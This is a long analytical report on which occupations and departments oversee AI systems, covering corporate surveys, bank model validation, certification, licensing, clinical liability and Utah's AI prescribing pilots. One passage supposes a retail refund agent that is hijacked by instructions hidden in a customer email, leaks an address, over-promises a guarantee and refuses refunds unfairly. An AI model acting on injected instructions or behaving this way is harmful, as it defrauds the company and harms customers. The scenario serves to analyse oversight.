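Integrators have a better case than procurement staff for control over this work, judged by the five questions drawn from Abbott. They see the hazards in the connections and can remove many of them on their own, and their ideas about data flows and failure carry over from one customer to the next. But they usually see the system for only a few months, and no law gives them a named role. Article 25 also discourages them from claiming a larger one. An integrator that substantially changes a high-risk system may become its provider and take on the testing, paperwork and potential fines that follow, so its lawyers have reason to prefer small changes under the customer's name. Architects weighed the role of principal designer in a similar way.

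Procurement staff are well placed to price risk and, where policy allows, to refuse it, but the way they judge risk is a problem. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that cost thresholds exist to "triage risk", with the price showing which projects are riskiest. This works tolerably for school buses, but by the same measure a free chatbot that answers residents' questions about benefits carries no risk. Procurement staff also don't seem to be competing for responsibility for AI. Sixteen of the 19 people interviewed worked in IT or innovation departments, although the researchers were partly looking for such people, and IT staff ran the new AI reviews in all three cities that had them. IT chiefs' control of AI purchasing elsewhere fits the same pattern.

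Lawyers and privacy officers do want the work. Law firms wrote much of the recent advice on AI contracts, and the privacy officers' professional body, IAPP (2025), ran a congress session on when a buyer becomes a provider and how contracts can divide the duties. Both occupations can extend concepts from their own fields, such as warranty or impact assessment, and earn fees or standing by doing so. Procurement staff may end up filling in forms that lawyers have drafted, which Abbott would call subordination.

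Lawyers and privacy officers are not offering to test the product once it is running. One of the seven cities bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so the staff devised their own measures. Four interviewees evaluated AI products themselves. Seven interviewees thought this was the vendor's job, although vendors have little reason to report unfavourable results about their own products.

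## Which departments hold AI safety inside organisations?

IT staff run the AI reviews in some American cities. In companies, it is less clear who is in charge of AI. Depending on the survey, it seems to be the privacy team, the IT chief, the chief executive or the board.

The organisations behind these surveys have different members and customers. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey by the privacy association IAPP. ISACA (2026), which certifies IT auditors and security managers, polled people in those fields. Schellman, which audits companies' security and AI controls, described its survey in two articles, *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) and *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026). BSI, Britain's national standards body, based *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) on a survey it ran in 2025. *Where Are the AI Governance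 Roles?* (2026) is the only academic study of the five.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinella and colleagues, spring 2024 | 671 people, mainly privacy professionals | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, security 5% |
| BSI, 2025 | Over 850 business leaders in eight countries | Who is primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk | 31% of chief executives named themselves |
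| ISACA, 2026 | Over 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and new technology | Who has ultimate responsibility | Board or executives 28%, don't know 20%, chief information or technology officer 18%, chief information security officer 13% |
| Schellman, 2026 | Companies, number not stated in the articles | Who decides on AI purchases, and who is accountable when something goes wrong | Chief information officer (CIO) or head of IT 42% for purchases, CIO 37% for failures |
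| *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, 2026 | Senior managers at 351 organisations | To whom the most senior AI governance role reports | Not sure 79, chief risk officer 48, chief information or technology officer 32 |

Most of these answers could be true of a single organisation. At a hospital, the privacy officer may write the assessments, the CIO may sign for the software, and the board may have to answer for a death. IAPP's question comes closest to covering who organises the work, while ISACA's is about who is ultimately accountable for it. Only Schellman's question about purchasing comes near the authority to stop a system, since someone who can approve a purchase can usually refuse it.

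### Does each body find its own members in charge?

Survey answers depend partly on who is asked. IAPP's respondents ranked privacy and legal joint first, and only 5% named security. Among ISACA's respondents, many of whom work in security, 13% named the chief information security officer. BSI surveyed business leaders, and nearly a third of the chief executives named themselves.

The bias doesn't seem large, though. Even among IAPP's respondents, 78% put someone other than the privacy team in charge, and ISACA's chose the board more often than any single technical chief. Both associations recruit respondents from their own fields, and IAPP sent its next questionnaire to its worldwide membership (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*). The Schellman articles don't describe who answered, so readers can't check them for the same bias. Schellman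 and BSI both sell AI governance audits, and both concluded that most companies' AI governance needs strengthening.

The wording of the question has a much bigger effect. In IAPP's 2023 survey, published in its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), 63% of organisations had given their privacy function some responsibility for AI governance. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report* (2024) found that 55% of privacy professionals worked in departments with such duties. Yet when IAPP asked in 2024 which department had primary responsibility, only 22% named privacy. So privacy staff often help govern AI, but are in charge of it much less often.

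*Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, AdExchanger's interview with Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, cites IAPP research in which 67% of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility. That is three times the published figure.

The 67% probably comes from a one-page infographic that IAPP issued with the 2025 report. In it, 52% of organisations overall were confident they could comply with the EU's AI Act, but the share was higher in some groups, including 67% "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". AdExchanger uses almost the same words, but presents the 67% as the share of companies that have this arrangement. The claim could conceivably come from a newer IAPP survey, because AdExchanger also reports that 48% of companies lack the budget for governance staff, which doesn't match the 2025 report either. But the 22% comes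 from a known question and sample. Casovan conceded in the interview that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

Sentinella and colleagues conclude that privacy departments are better placed than IT to lead AI governance, because 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the Act where privacy led, but only 36% where IT led. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey measured confidence rather than compliance and many respondents were judging their own department. IT also led more often in organisations that didn't use AI, and only 19% of those were confident of complying, mostly because 46% thought the Act did not apply to them.

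### What each department would notice

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent answer customers' emails and pay refunds of up to £200. In one month, four things go wrong. A customer hides instructions in an email, and the agent pays him for goods he never bought. It copies one customer's address into a reply to another. It promises a third customer a longer guarantee than the company offers. It also refuses refunds more often to people who write poor English.

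The IT department controls the agent's accounts, so it could switch the agent off within minutes, and it probably bought the agent too. But IT staff mostly watch whether a system is running, and none of these four faults would interrupt the service. They may also have no clear instruction to look for anything else. IT led AI governance at 17% of the organisations in IAPP's sample, but at 21% of those that complained of having no clear mandate. Schellman reports that in most companies where the CIO decides on AI purchases, the CIO also answers for the results, so the person assessing the risk has a reason to underestimate it.

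Security staff are the most likely to catch the hidden instructions. They expect attacks, practise responding to them, and are usually allowed to disconnect a system in an emergency. Drawing on experience as a security chief, Gu writes in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that AI usually arrives through a practical request, such as a sales team wanting to summarise customer feedback, and quickly becomes a security and privacy question. The unfair refusals, however, involve no intruder, and security tools would probably record the agent as working normally.

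The misdirected address is a personal data breach, which privacy staff know how to handle. Some of their methods also apply to other AI risks. *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* (Troester-Falk) lists risk assessment, analysis of data use, supplier oversight, transparency and documentation as familiar parts of the work. IBM extended the system it had built to track privacy assessments to cover AI, and renamed its privacy office to match. However, data protection officers often lack technical skills, and privacy teams are short of staff. A separate ISACA survey on privacy (2026) found a median team size of five, down from eight a year earlier.

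Lawyers would recognise that the promised guarantee might bind the company. They can read new laws early and usually have the attention of senior management. In 2018, the joint legal and data protection department at the recruitment company Randstad was the first to see that machine learning might raise legal problems. It brought in the IT department, and AI governance has stayed with the lawyers. But a legal department mostly learns about a system from documents and complaints. Its job is to protect the company, which can mean advising colleagues to be careful about what they write down.

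Risk staff are best placed to find the unfair refusals, because the fault appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. They are used to questioning other departments' plans, and they often report to the board. Organisations in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* that knew who their most senior AI role reported to named the chief risk officer most often. Outside finance, however, many risk departments keep a register of what others report to them and don't test anything.

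### Committees and chief AI officers

Companies often respond to this division of knowledge by forming a committee. In IAPP's 2024 survey, 39% of organisations had an AI governance committee. Cisco (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 IT and security professionals with privacy duties and found that only 23% of organisations lacked one, though only 12% described theirs as mature and proactive. The two surveys had different respondents, so the growth is uncertain, but committees have probably spread quickly.

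A committee works best for reviewing AI projects before launch. At Mastercard, a core team of lawyers, compliance officers and data scientists screens AI projects and sends any that may be high-risk to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. At the telecoms company TELUS, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that tries to break new AI tools before their release. Neither arrangement would necessarily catch the retailer's refund pattern, which emerged after launch. Somebody would have to review the agent's decisions every week to catch it, which a committee of senior people won't do.

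Some companies have also appointed a chief AI officer. BSI names HSBC and Deloitte's British firm, which both did so in 2026, and reports that the number of appointments has been doubling each year at large American companies and fast-growing technology firms. It notes that companies typically create the post to set strategy, manage budgets and speed up adoption. Most chief AI officers are therefore closer to an "AI evangelist" than to a safety officer, and their duties are mixed in much the same way as those of chief AI officers in American federal agencies.

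Senior AI governance posts of any kind are still unusual. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* recruited organisations by searching company websites and job advertisements for signs of AI governance and then asking respondents to pass the survey on, which should overstate how common the roles are. Even so, only 22 of the 284 organisations that described their most senior AI governance role placed it among the top executives. Of the 285 that described the role's authority, 58 (about a fifth) said its holder could approve or veto a system. Another 113 called the role advisory but influential, 56 said it was limited to paperwork, and 39 called it symbolic.

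BSI found little evidence that any of the arrangements prevents failures better than the others. This isn't surprising, since nearly all the research is based on counts of job titles and policies rather than accidents.

### Banks check their own models

Banks have the clearest example of a department whose job is to test models and reject the bad ones. They relied on statistical models for lending and trading decisions long before language models existed, and a faulty model could cost a bank a lot of its own money. Large banks employ model validators to check the models their colleagues build or buy. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, described the method in their April 2011 guidance.

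Suppose a bank's lending team wants a new model that predicts which borrowers will stop repaying. The bank adds it to an inventory of all its models and rates how much damage it could do. A validator who had no part in building it reads the documentation and checks whether the data and method suit the purpose. She runs the model on data from borrowers its builders did not use, tests it against a simpler model, and compares its predictions with what past borrowers did. She can approve the model, limit its use or send it back. After launch, the bank keeps comparing predictions with results and validates the model again if it changes significantly.

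The American supervisors called the aim "effective challenge" and thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator's pay should not depend on the model going live, and she needs to understand the model as well as its builders do and have enough standing to get it changed. England's clinical safety officers mostly lack that standing, and data protection officers are independent but have no veto. Bank examiners also inspect the validators' work, which gives managers a reason to listen to the validators.

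The 2011 guidance applies the same principles to models from outside suppliers. If a supplier won't reveal how its model works, the validator relies more on testing its output. Under such a system, the hospital's discharge tool would have needed another check after the developer replaced the model, if someone had told the hospital about the replacement.

Validators can also fail, as JPMorgan's did in January 2012 when they approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The error helped hide the risk and was one of several causes of the bank's later loss of about $6 billion on the portfolio. JPMorgan's own investigation found that the reviewers had been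 under pressure to finish quickly, because the trading unit was exceeding its risk limits and the new model would bring it back within them.

The method would also be hard to copy elsewhere. A validator can cheaply check a model's predictions against records of which loans went unpaid. A hospital has no such record of whether a letter left out something important, so it would have to pay clinicians to read samples. Banks can afford specialist staff because they run the same models on millions of customers. A council with forty small AI tools could probably test only three or four this thoroughly.

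### Is AI governance becoming a profession?

IAPP has argued for several years that AI governance should become a profession. *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, written when the AI Act was still a draft, compares the field to law and medicine and says that ethical principles will depend on credentialed professionals with a shared understanding of them. IAPP developed a body of knowledge with help from companies including IBM, faster than it normally would, and based its AI Governance Professional certificate on it. Competitors have followed, and *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA is adding an AI credential focused on governance.

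In Abbott's terms, two established occupations are trying to claim the same new work. Neither certificate gives its holder exclusive rights, so an uncertified person can legally oversee a hospital's AI. A certificate may help someone get hired, but it is far weaker than a doctor's licence. Both associations earn money from training and exams, so they would benefit if employers came to expect certification.

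In IAPP's 2024 survey, 98% of organisations expected to need more people for AI governance within a year, about ten on average, but only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals. Many seem to have planned to give the work to existing staff.

IAPP's own later research also suggests that AI governance is a collection of tasks more than a single job. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, Casovan analysed job advertisements from January to July 2026 and sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. She concludes that it is "spread across a variety of roles". SFIA, which publishes a widely used framework of IT skills, also describes AI governance as a set of coordinated responsibilities and warns that job titles alone don't define who is accountable. If that is right, the certificates will mostly add a skill to existing occupations,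 such as law.

Assurance, the work of checking AI systems and organisations for somebody else's benefit, has a better chance of becoming a separate occupation. Auditors already have a recognisable job, and their customers need a reason to trust them. Companies can now obtain certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Schellman describes a newer standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for independent AI assurance that envisaged a professional certification or registration scheme, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework.

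Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor would check that the retailer had assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and planned for monitoring, but could certify the retailer without testing whether the agent treats customers fairly. The retailer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one.

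### Should engineers need a licence?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, a much stronger measure than a voluntary certificate. Licensed engineers would write technical standards for each field and discipline members who ignored them. Sharma argues that engineers now follow the orders of profit-seeking companies, that governments lack the expertise and speed to correct those companies, and that lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed. A professional duty would give engineers some control over design decisions that their employers now make.

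The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed often thought that preventing harm was somebody else's job, and a licence would make it partly theirs. An engineer who refused to remove a safety check could also point to a rule that any licensed replacement would also have to follow.

The main practical objection to licensing AI engineers is that there isn't yet much agreement on what they should know. Medicine and structural engineering built their exams on methods that practitioners had tested for decades, whereas AI methods change every few months. Computing has faced this problem before. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought it was premature. The body that sets American engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013, but only 81 candidates had taken it when the body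 announced that the April 2019 exam would be the last.

A licence might also fail to cover the people who matter. Most American states exempt engineers who design products inside a manufacturing company from licensing, so a law that covered AI engineers in similar jobs would be stricter than the rules for many people who design cars. Licensing could also favour large companies, which can pay for exams and legal advice more easily than start-ups or volunteers who write open-source code. The most serious gap for a deployer is that Sharma's proposal covers only the people who build AI. The missing allergy came from the combination of a new model, a prompt and one hospital's records, and it could have happened even if every engineer involved had held a licence.

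If licensing comes at all, it would make more sense to license independent assessors before builders. There are fewer assessors, their work is easier to define, and a regulator could refuse to accept reports from anyone without a licence. That would give licence holders an exclusive right to some of the work, which no AI governance certificate does now.

### When software does the checking

All these arrangements assume that people will examine what AI systems do, but often they don't. In ISACA's 2026 poll, only 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect. Another 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when alerted to a possible problem. 20% did not know how their organisation oversaw AI decisions.

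These figures don't show that the remaining actions are dangerous. ISACA's category could include both an agent that files an email and one that pays an invoice, and nobody needs to approve every filed email. The 36% also doesn't measure how carefully people look before they approve. But if the respondents are right, staff at roughly a tenth of organisations depend entirely on an alert, and software usually decides when to send one.

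Companies have been slow to decide who is responsible for those alerts. Schellman found that 46% of the organisations it surveyed had AI agents in production. Of those testing or using agents, only 52% had defined when a human must oversee or take over, and 54% had assigned clear responsibility for agents' decisions. Organisations with mature governance were more than three times as likely to have agents in production (78% against 22%). Schellman suggests that good governance makes companies readier to use agents. It is equally possible that companies write the rules once they have agents, or that large companies tend to have both more governance and more agents.

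Stopping an agent can be harder than noticing that something is wrong. Of ISACA's respondents, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it could do so within an hour. Many of these respondents audit or secure their employers' systems, so few of their colleagues are likely to know either.

At the retailer, a manager might set the system to alert a person whenever the agent pays a refund of more than £150. The alert would catch some large frauds, but it would not show anyone the refunds that the agent refused. Whoever chose that rule decided which of the agent's mistakes a person would see. That was probably somebody in IT or customer service who was filling in a settings page and had no AI job title or certificate.

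## What falls to clinicians when hospitals deploy AI?

In a hospital, the person who sees an AI system's output is usually a licensed clinician. If a doctor acts on the system's bad advice, the patient can sue, and a licensing board can restrict or revoke the doctor's licence. The staff who test, configure and monitor the system seldom face either risk.

A malpractice court mostly treats an AI recommendation as one more piece of information. It asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is what a competent doctor would have done for that patient. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* describes how the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen apply this to AI. A doctor risks liability by rejecting a correct recommendation of standard treatment or by following a wrong recommendation of unusual treatment, because both depart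 from standard care. A cautious doctor will therefore use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway, and patients will gain little even when the tool is better than ordinary practice.

Two experiments with mock jurors, reported in Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), suggest that AI can also strengthen the case against a doctor. In the first, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the story involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the second, about three quarters of the jurors found against a radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had first looked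 at it unaided.

Reading about a case is very different from sitting through a trial. But a radiologist doesn't choose the tool's false alarm rate, and often won't choose whether the software shows its flag before or after the radiologist reads the scan. The supplier and the hospital's informatics staff, who fit software to clinical work, make these choices, probably without thinking about how they might matter in a lawsuit.

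### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal liability for AI systems they can neither inspect nor change, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

In one example, a tool reads a diabetic patient's records and recommends insulin. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgement. Under NHS guidance, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Developers benefit from this arrangement because a product that only supports a clinician's decision reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that makes a diagnosis.

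English law makes the doctor the easiest person to sue. A patient who claims against the developer has to prove a defect in an opaque product, which takes expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't appear to cover software sold without hardware. It also covers only defects present when the product was supplied, so it would not cover a defect introduced by a later update, like the one that spoiled the discharge letters. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but she would have the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract may rule it out. The EU has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

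*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a claim about the doctor matters even though the hospital normally pays the damages. A lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally whoever pays, and a developer that never pays has little reason to make its system better than the market demands. Regulators can also remove a bad doctor from practice, but nobody does the equivalent for software companies. Lawton and colleagues add that the hospital is liable for its employee only if the employee is found to be at fault. Clinicians involved in serious errors can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and if they can't find out why the tool failed, they can't learn from the experience.

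The main counterargument is that only the clinician can judge the individual patient. The tool has only the information entered in the record, while the doctor may also know that the patient lives alone, dreads needles and has hands too unsteady to inject himself. Lawton and colleagues accept this, since in their account only the clinician brings in the patient's circumstances and wishes.

The doctor should decide whether to follow an AI tool's recommendation, but she should not answer for every way it can go wrong. If she accepts a recommendation of insulin for a man whose hands are too unsteady to inject it, the error is hers. If the recommendation was wrong because the developer trained the tool on few patients like him, she had no way of knowing. Most disputes will fall between these cases, over errors a doctor would have caught with twenty more minutes, and the hospital decides how much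 time she has.

Lawton and colleagues would rather change the tool. It could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack, and leave the recommendation to a conversation between doctor and patient. They expect clinicians to be more willing to accept liability for decisions they understand. If the predictions were wrong, a reformed product liability law would address the developer's liability. Their argument is legal, and they don't count how many clinicians patients have sued over AI. Lawton runs clinical AI for Bradford's hospitals and describes himself in his declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

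### How prescribers divide responsibility

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and 86% already used AI at work.

At most 5% of respondents supported letting AI write new prescriptions alone, even for low-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs to patients without complicated conditions. Most (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped and referred a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold.

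That safeguard works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about nine times in ten when its confidence is 90%. Respondents rated a system with calibrated referrals as safer than one that never referred anything, but rated one with uncalibrated referrals as less safe, presumably because it would give people false reassurance. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should set the threshold.

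LaRocco and colleagues then asked who was responsible after an AI's new prescription caused a serious drug reaction. For each of four versions of the story, respondents scored five parties from 0 to 5: the developer, the regulator that cleared the system, the health system that deployed it, the patient's clinician, and the patient, who had consented to its use. In two versions, the AI acted alone and didn't reveal its confidence. In the other two, it stated its confidence and referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the AI was confident in one version and unsure in the other.

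The three organisations scored higher on average than the two individuals in all four versions. The gap was least clear when an unsure AI referred the case and the clinician approved it. Clinicians scored 0.16 points lower when they approved a confident AI's prescription than an unsure one's. When the AI acted alone, developers scored 0.29 points higher if it was confident.

The headline comparison is weaker evidence about clinicians than it seems. It averages the clinician with the patient, whom respondents always rated lowest, so the clinician's own score could be high while the average stayed low. The caption to the study's chart describes the referred cases as exceptions to the pattern, but the main text does not. Referral, stated confidence and the clinician's agreement also all changed together, so the survey can't show which of them shifted responsibility. A shift of 0.16 on a five-point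 scale is small, and clinicians have an obvious interest in the answer.

The direction of the finding is still believable, because a clinician who has looked at a case and agreed takes on some responsibility for it. LaRocco and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians would still accept this responsibility if they had less time for the case than they wanted. One respondent thought, as an insurer would, that "if providers are taking liability, they should be compensated".

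LaRocco and colleagues also propose dividing responsibility according to why the AI was uncertain. When good evidence supports several treatments, the clinician who chooses between them should answer for the choice. When the system has seen too few similar patients, the developer should answer if the system failed to recognise its limits. Respondents drew a similar distinction, with 71% wanting to see competing options in ambiguous cases and 46.9% wanting only the clinical data, without a recommendation, in unfamiliar ones. The rule is fair, but a court could apply it only if the system recorded its uncertainty for every prescription, and language models tend to be overconfident.

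### The people who test the tools

Clinicians see a tool's results one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell when it doesn't work. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model, which came from the records company Epic. Over 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. A ward doctor would have noticed only that many alerts were useless. Measuring the model's accuracy required comparing thousands of alerts with what later happened to the patients.

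Many hospitals don't check the AI models they use for accuracy or bias. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Health Affairs*. They found that 65% used AI or other predictive models, and that most of these hospitals got models from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have done these checks. The results are self-reported and don't show how long the checks took. The survey also predates most of the AI tools that draft letters and notes.

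Radiology and radiotherapy departments are better prepared because they employ medical physicists, who look after equipment such as scanners and radiation machines. A physicist tests a new machine before it is used on patients, keeps the results as a baseline, and tests it again at set intervals and after repairs. American law requires a physicist to survey every mammography unit each year. The same routine works for software that outlines a patient's organs so that the radiation beam can avoid them. The physicist runs it on past patients' scans, compares its outlines with those that doctors drew, and repeats the comparison after each update. If the software does badly, the physicist can usually keep it out of clinical use.

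Testing against a known reference, as physicists do, is in Abbott's terms a general idea that extends easily to AI. Physicists are the closest thing a hospital has to a bank's model validators, but hospitals have few of them. Their legal role concerns radiation and imaging, and no rule requires them to look at a discharge tool.

Elsewhere, the work is divided among several occupations. Informatics staff choose what appears on screen, and IT staff control accounts and versions. Pharmacists catch drug errors. One English pharmacist caught an error involving an allergy list that put penicillamine next to penicillin. In England, clinical safety officers are also involved.

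Nurses do some of the least visible work. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built to predict sepsis. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the predictions on a tablet, away from the emergency department. When the tool rated a patient as high-risk, a nurse read the chart and telephoned the emergency doctor.

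The nurse was therefore advising a more senior colleague about a patient she had never met, based on a score neither of them could explain. The nurses worked out for themselves when to call, what to have ready in case the doctor objected, and how to raise the matter without seeming to correct anyone. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mends the disruption a new tool causes in existing routines. Like the health workers in Kellogg's study, the nurses made cooperation possible by considering other people's pride and time.

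The study covers one hospital that had put unusual care into the tool, and it doesn't measure whether the calls saved lives. But it suggests that if the hospital gave the calls to a busier team, or replaced them with an automatic message, doctors might stop acting on the predictions. No test of the model would find this hazard, because the predictions would be just as accurate.

### Committees, failure reviews and accreditation

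Some hospitals have made a committee responsible for coordinating this work. Duke's committee requires staff to register any algorithm that will influence care. A new model first runs on current patients with its predictions hidden from clinicians. If the predictions are good enough, the model goes to a limited group of users, and then into general use. The committee reviews the evidence at each step and can hold the model back, which gives it more authority than most of the corporate committees in the surveys. A rural hospital with sixty beds doesn't have a medical school full of statisticians to draw on, as Duke does.

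A committee that approves models still needs a way to learn from individual mistakes. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose adapting surgeons' morbidity and mortality meetings, which review deaths and complications to find out what to change, without blaming anyone. An AI version would begin when somebody reports an error or a near miss. The clinician would record what the tool produced, what a safe output would have been and what happened next. Investigators would add the model version and the logs if they could get them. A group that includes clinicians, informatics staff and a pharmacist would then classify the case in four steps.

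For the missing allergy, the trigger would be the developer's new model, the mechanism would be a shorter summary that dropped old reactions, and the effect on care would be the next doctor prescribing penicillin. The corrective action could be the few lines of code that copy the allergy field into every letter. Mui and colleagues want the process to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". The group would name a person to make the change and a date to check on it. If nobody could establish which version of the model wrote the letter, the group would record that as a separate fault.

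Their evidence is only a first trial. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases, including one in which the AI recommended a daily dose of a drug that patients take weekly, and agreed on all twenty classifications. The clinicians' initials match those of two of the authors, who presumably knew the scheme well. If the remedy is a change to the model, the group can only ask the supplier to make it.

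The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, could put outside pressure on them. In September 2025 it published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up formal governance of AI, protect patients' data, check tools for bias, train staff, monitor quality after launch and report safety problems confidentially.

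The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it. The two organisations promised more detailed playbooks and an optional certificate. But Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts Joint Commission accreditation as proof that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. If the commission turned the guidance into an accreditation standard, a hospital that didn't monitor its AI could put much of its income at risk. England's clinical safety standards never carried such a sanction.

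### Utah withdraws the physician in stages

Utah is testing a smaller role for clinicians in prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state let software from the company Doctronic renew clinicians' existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

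In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the software must refer doubtful cases to a physician, and the pilot continued. The board can discipline a doctor who prescribes badly, but it could only make recommendations about a company that prescribes.

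ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that, in early results, Doctronic's software renewed 72% of prescriptions and referred the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals, or 97% after a second physician's review, and nobody reported any harm. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

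In October the state went further and let Nolla Health's app issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the app scores the acne. Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages. The last column below is an estimate of how a claim would go.

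| Stage | What physicians do | Who would probably answer for a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Both physicians, and the company |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The company, and the physician if the review missed the error |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every referral or side effect | The company, in nearly all cases |

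Suppose the app prescribes a cream to a woman who has reacted badly to one of its ingredients. In the first stage, two physicians have a chance to stop the prescription. In the second, she may use the cream for a week before anyone reviews the prescription. In the third, there is a 90% chance that nobody will review it unless she complains.

Nolla can move to the next stage only with the state's written approval, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because even if none of 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about six in a thousand. Having a physician review a sample of prescriptions is a weaker check still. If the app issues 500 prescriptions a month and gets one in 200 wrong, two or three patients a month would receive a bad prescription, but a physician who reads 50 would find one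 only about every four months, which seems tolerable for acne cream but much less so for insulin.

Nolla can't pass its responsibility on as software suppliers usually do. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and bars its terms of use from limiting its liability for harm from the AI's output. A patient who suffers physical harm keeps every legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The state's AI policy office granted the relief in consultation with the licensing division, which regulates doctors, but the agreement doesn't list that division among those who may still seek remedies for physical harm. During the trial, then, a patient can sue Nolla much as she could sue a doctor, but Nolla largely doesn't face the threat of losing a licence,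 as doctors do.

In November, Utah's AI office published a draft law that would set permanent rules. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would count a clinician's review as meaningful only if the clinician judges the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect and has the power to reject it. Reviewing a sample or reviewing afterwards wouldn't count, so only Nolla's first stage would qualify. Review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time wouldn't count either. This goes further than the EU's rules, which leave "authority" undefined.

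The draft also addresses liability sinks. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The hospital and the developer would get no such protection. Where a system acts before any clinician reviews it, the law would treat whoever controls it as a health care provider, who could face a malpractice claim for the full amount. Control would include the "practical ability to deploy, configure, direct, constrain, or disable the system".

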